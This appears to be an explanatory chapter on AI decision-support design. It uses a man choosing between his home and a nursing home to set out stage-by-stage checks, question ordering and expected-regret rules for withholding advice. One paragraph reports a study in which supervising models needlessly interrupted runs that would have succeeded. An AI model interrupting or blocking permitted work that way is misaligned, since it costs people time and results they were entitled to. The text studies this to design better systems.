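A developer who can predict that an assistant will recommend the nursing home hasn't necessarily found out why. On one service, another method predicted the agent's choices about as well as this technique but was much worse at recovering the information behind them. It would help to test the suspected assumption on another decision, such as which holiday the assistant suggests. Since the technique can expose private information, developers should use invented users for such tests. The study covered information that systems had kept or received about a user, so it doesn't show how well the technique would find habits a model learned in training.

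### The checks side by side

Each stage has a check that can reveal its typical error, and each check has a blind spot:

| Stage | Typical sign of error | Check | What the check can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whose values count | Advice changes with the typist | Submit the same case as each person | A false claim of authority to decide |
| Forming first assumptions | Ranking depends on an unconfirmed note | Remove one assumption at a time | Several notes that support the same wrong guess |
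| Choosing a question | High confidence about a topic it never raised | Reserve questions that the usual score wouldn't pick | Topics that nobody thought to include |
| Wording and interpreting | Answers conflict when the question is reversed | Ask about the tradeoff from both sides | A bias that affects both wordings |
| Generating options | Every option is of the same kind | Search with an opposed profile | Options that neither the model nor the user thinks of |
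| Ranking | Order doesn't follow the weights | Enter known weights and scores | Missing options, and weights that were wrong on arrival |
| Presenting: order and default | People choose whatever is first or ticked | Vary the order and remove the tick | Whether the choice suited the person |
| Presenting: explanation | Reasons change with the listener but the advice doesn't | Compare opposite profiles | An accurate explanation of a wrong ranking |
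| Learning from the response | Confidence grows after choices from a narrow list | Recalculate with the options the person saw | A lasting change in values that the system caused |

A system can pass the check at one stage and still give bad advice because of a fault at another.

### Spending the user's attention

Tomas may be willing to answer only three or four questions, so the system should begin with checks that don't need him. It can recalculate the ranking in ordinary code, remove unconfirmed notes, and search for options under an opposed profile. Testing the effects of order and defaults requires many users, so the developer should do it before Tomas arrives.

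The wider search should come early, even though adding his own home wouldn't change the recommendation by itself. It takes none of his time, and without it the system could ask him a tradeoff question about the wrong pair of homes.

The system can then ask Tomas questions in this order:

1. Whose decision is this, if the request leaves any doubt?
2. What is missing from the list?
3. Which of two homes would he choose, when they differ on the tradeoff that decides the ranking?
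4. Would he make the same tradeoff if the system asked about it from the opposite side?

The third question would often come first if questions were ranked by expected benefit alone. If the system gives "independence first" and "safety first" equal probability and Tomas's answer is 90% reliable, asking it reduces expected regret by about 7.5 points compared with recommending a home straight away. The question about whose decision it is reduces regret by only about 1.2 points on average, according to the earlier estimate. But the 7.5-point estimate is valid only if the answer describes Tomas's values. If his daughter describes her own values instead, her answer will make the system more confident in the wrong profile.

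The list comes before the tradeoff for a similar reason. If Tomas mentions an arrangement that the search missed, the system may need to ask about a different tradeoff.

This order shouldn't override what he volunteers. If he begins by saying he can't afford the nursing home, the system should check his budget first, because the check could rule out that option and make a question about it pointless.

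Extra checks also have a drawback when nothing is wrong. In a second test, Canale and Soulis had models supervise runs in progress and deducted 5 points for every interruption. Each of the five supervisors interrupted between one and eight of the 25 runs that would have succeeded anyway. A system that questions every assumption could similarly tire Tomas before it reaches the one that matters. It should skip any question whose answers would all lead to the same advice, unless the question tests an assumption that could have hidden a better option.

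### When to withhold a recommendation

The system should not recommend a single option when its best option has a higher expected regret than letting the person choose unaided. Suppose, as in the example about defaults, that people lose 3 points on average when they choose by themselves. If the system considers the two profiles equally likely, its best recommendation is Tomas's own home, with an expected regret of 0.5 × 19.25, or about 9.6 points. This is more than 3 points, so the system should let him choose.

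If he then picks the home with more independence, the probability of "independence first" rises to 90%. The expected regret of recommending his own home falls to about 1.9 points, so the system can recommend it. If his answer to the reversed question agrees, the expected regret falls further, to about 0.2 points. If it conflicts, the probability returns to 50% and the system should withhold its recommendation again. The reversed question is therefore useful even though no answer to it would put the nursing home first.

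Like the stopping rules described earlier, this rule fails if the system is confidently wrong, because the system would then recommend the nursing home without asking Tomas anything. For a decision as serious as moving house, the system should also wait until he has answered at least one question that could have reversed its advice. As with defaults, the system's past error rate is a better guide than its confidence.

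Some problems justify withholding a recommendation regardless of the expected regret. It may be unclear whose values should govern the decision, identical runs may recommend different homes, or the advice may depend on a note that nobody can trace to anything Tomas said.

The system can help Tomas without recommending an option. It can tell him that his own home ranks first if he values independence most and the nursing home ranks first if he values safety most, then describe what daily life would be like in each place and what would happen if he fell. It should still state any urgent risk plainly, such as that he can't safely get to the bathroom alone.

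Waiting can also be harmful. If Tomas has to leave hospital on Friday, the system could suggest a safe temporary arrangement that is easy to reverse, such as a short stay in the nursing home while he keeps his house. It should give a date for reviewing the decision and should not treat his acceptance of the short stay as evidence that he wants to live there.
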